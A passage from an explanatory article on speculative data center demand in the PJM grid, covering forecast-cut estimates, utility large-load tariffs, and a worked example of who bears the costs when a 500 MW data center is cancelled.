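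| Sightline Climate, 2026 | Up to 50 percent | Announced large data centers for 2026 that might not materialize |
| Jefferies, 2026 | 6,800 MW could fall to 630 MW | PJM's backstop purchase after utilities cut their forecasts |

Klaus and MacCarthy collected the Wood Mackenzie, Sightline and local opposition figures. None of the rows is a cancellation rate, because a stalled project may restart and a developer can announce a data center without ever asking a utility for power. AEP Ohio's figures are the most useful for ratepayers because they cover requests the utility had received.

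Utilities now have more ways to discourage weak projects. The think tank RMI reviewed 65 large-load tariffs that utilities had adopted or proposed by late 2025. About a third had multiyear minimum payments, more than half had collateral or other credit protections, and roughly half had exit fees, according to Canary Media. The research firm Enverus estimated that terms like AEP Ohio's could add $10 million to a 100 MW data center's first-year costs and cut new connection requests by half, Utility Dive reported. This forecast doesn't separate speculative projects from real ones.

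Utilities don't always want to shrink their forecasts, because they earn a return on what they build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists this profit model among the obstacles, along with public opposition and changing state policies. The Department of Energy wants better tracking of projects that arrive late, shrink or disappear, so that regulators can charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would help most before PJM buys capacity. Afterwards, regulators can use it to identify who caused a cost, but they still need a contract or collateral to collect the money.

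### What one cancelled data center leaves behind

Suppose a technology company plans a 500 MW data center in a PJM zone with 10,000 MW of existing peak demand. It signs a 20-year PPA for 500 MW of existing nuclear output at $80 per megawatt-hour. PJM includes the data center in the forecast for its July 2026 auction, then buys matching new capacity through the backstop. The utility finishes a $400 million line to the site before the company cancels the project in spring 2028.

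At PJM's usual ratio, 500 MW of peak demand requires about 470 MW of accredited capacity. The table assumes that the company resells its nuclear power at $50, the backstop plants are promised an average of $555 per megawatt-day, and the auction price stays at $325. It also assumes that no state rule or agreement makes the company pay for the capacity or the line.

| | Yearly loss | Who holds it | Yearly cost to a household using 2.5 kW at the peak |
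|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear PPA | $121 million | The technology company | nothing |
| Capacity for 2028/29 | $56 million, for one year | Customers across PJM | about $1 |
| Backstop, up to 15 years | $39 million | Suppliers in the zone, and then their customers | about $10 |
| Transmission line | $48 million | Customers in the zone | $12 |

The technology company loses the most each year if the demand does not arrive, assuming it cannot easily get out of its power purchase agreement. If it can cancel cheaply, Constellation has to find another buyer and takes the loss instead.

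The $56 million for capacity is what the data center would have contributed if it had opened. Leaving this one project out of the forecast would not have saved other customers that money, because PJM was so short of capacity that it bought nearly everything offered and paid the capped price. Leaving out many projects could have lowered the price.

The backstop lasts much longer, and over 15 years the zone would owe about $590 million for capacity it bought because of one customer. If the data center never opened, PJM might have no supplier to bill for it, so the cost would probably fall on the other suppliers in the zone unless the state or utility had secured a guarantee in advance. If the auction price fell to $29, as in 2024/25, the yearly cost would rise to about $90 million, or $23 for the household.

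FERC's suggested minimum payment would cover a little over half of the yearly loss on the line. Minimum bills and exit fees set by states could cover some of that loss while the contract lasts, but there may be nothing to collect if the company never signed an agreement.

If another data center took over the site, used the line and paid for the capacity, most of these losses would disappear. A takeover is quite likely while PJM is short of power and developers are competing for connections. Even without a replacement, the unused 470 MW would make the grid slightly more reliable. The danger for ratepayers is that many companies cancel at once, when utilities can't find new customers for the lines and low auction prices make the backstop most expensive.
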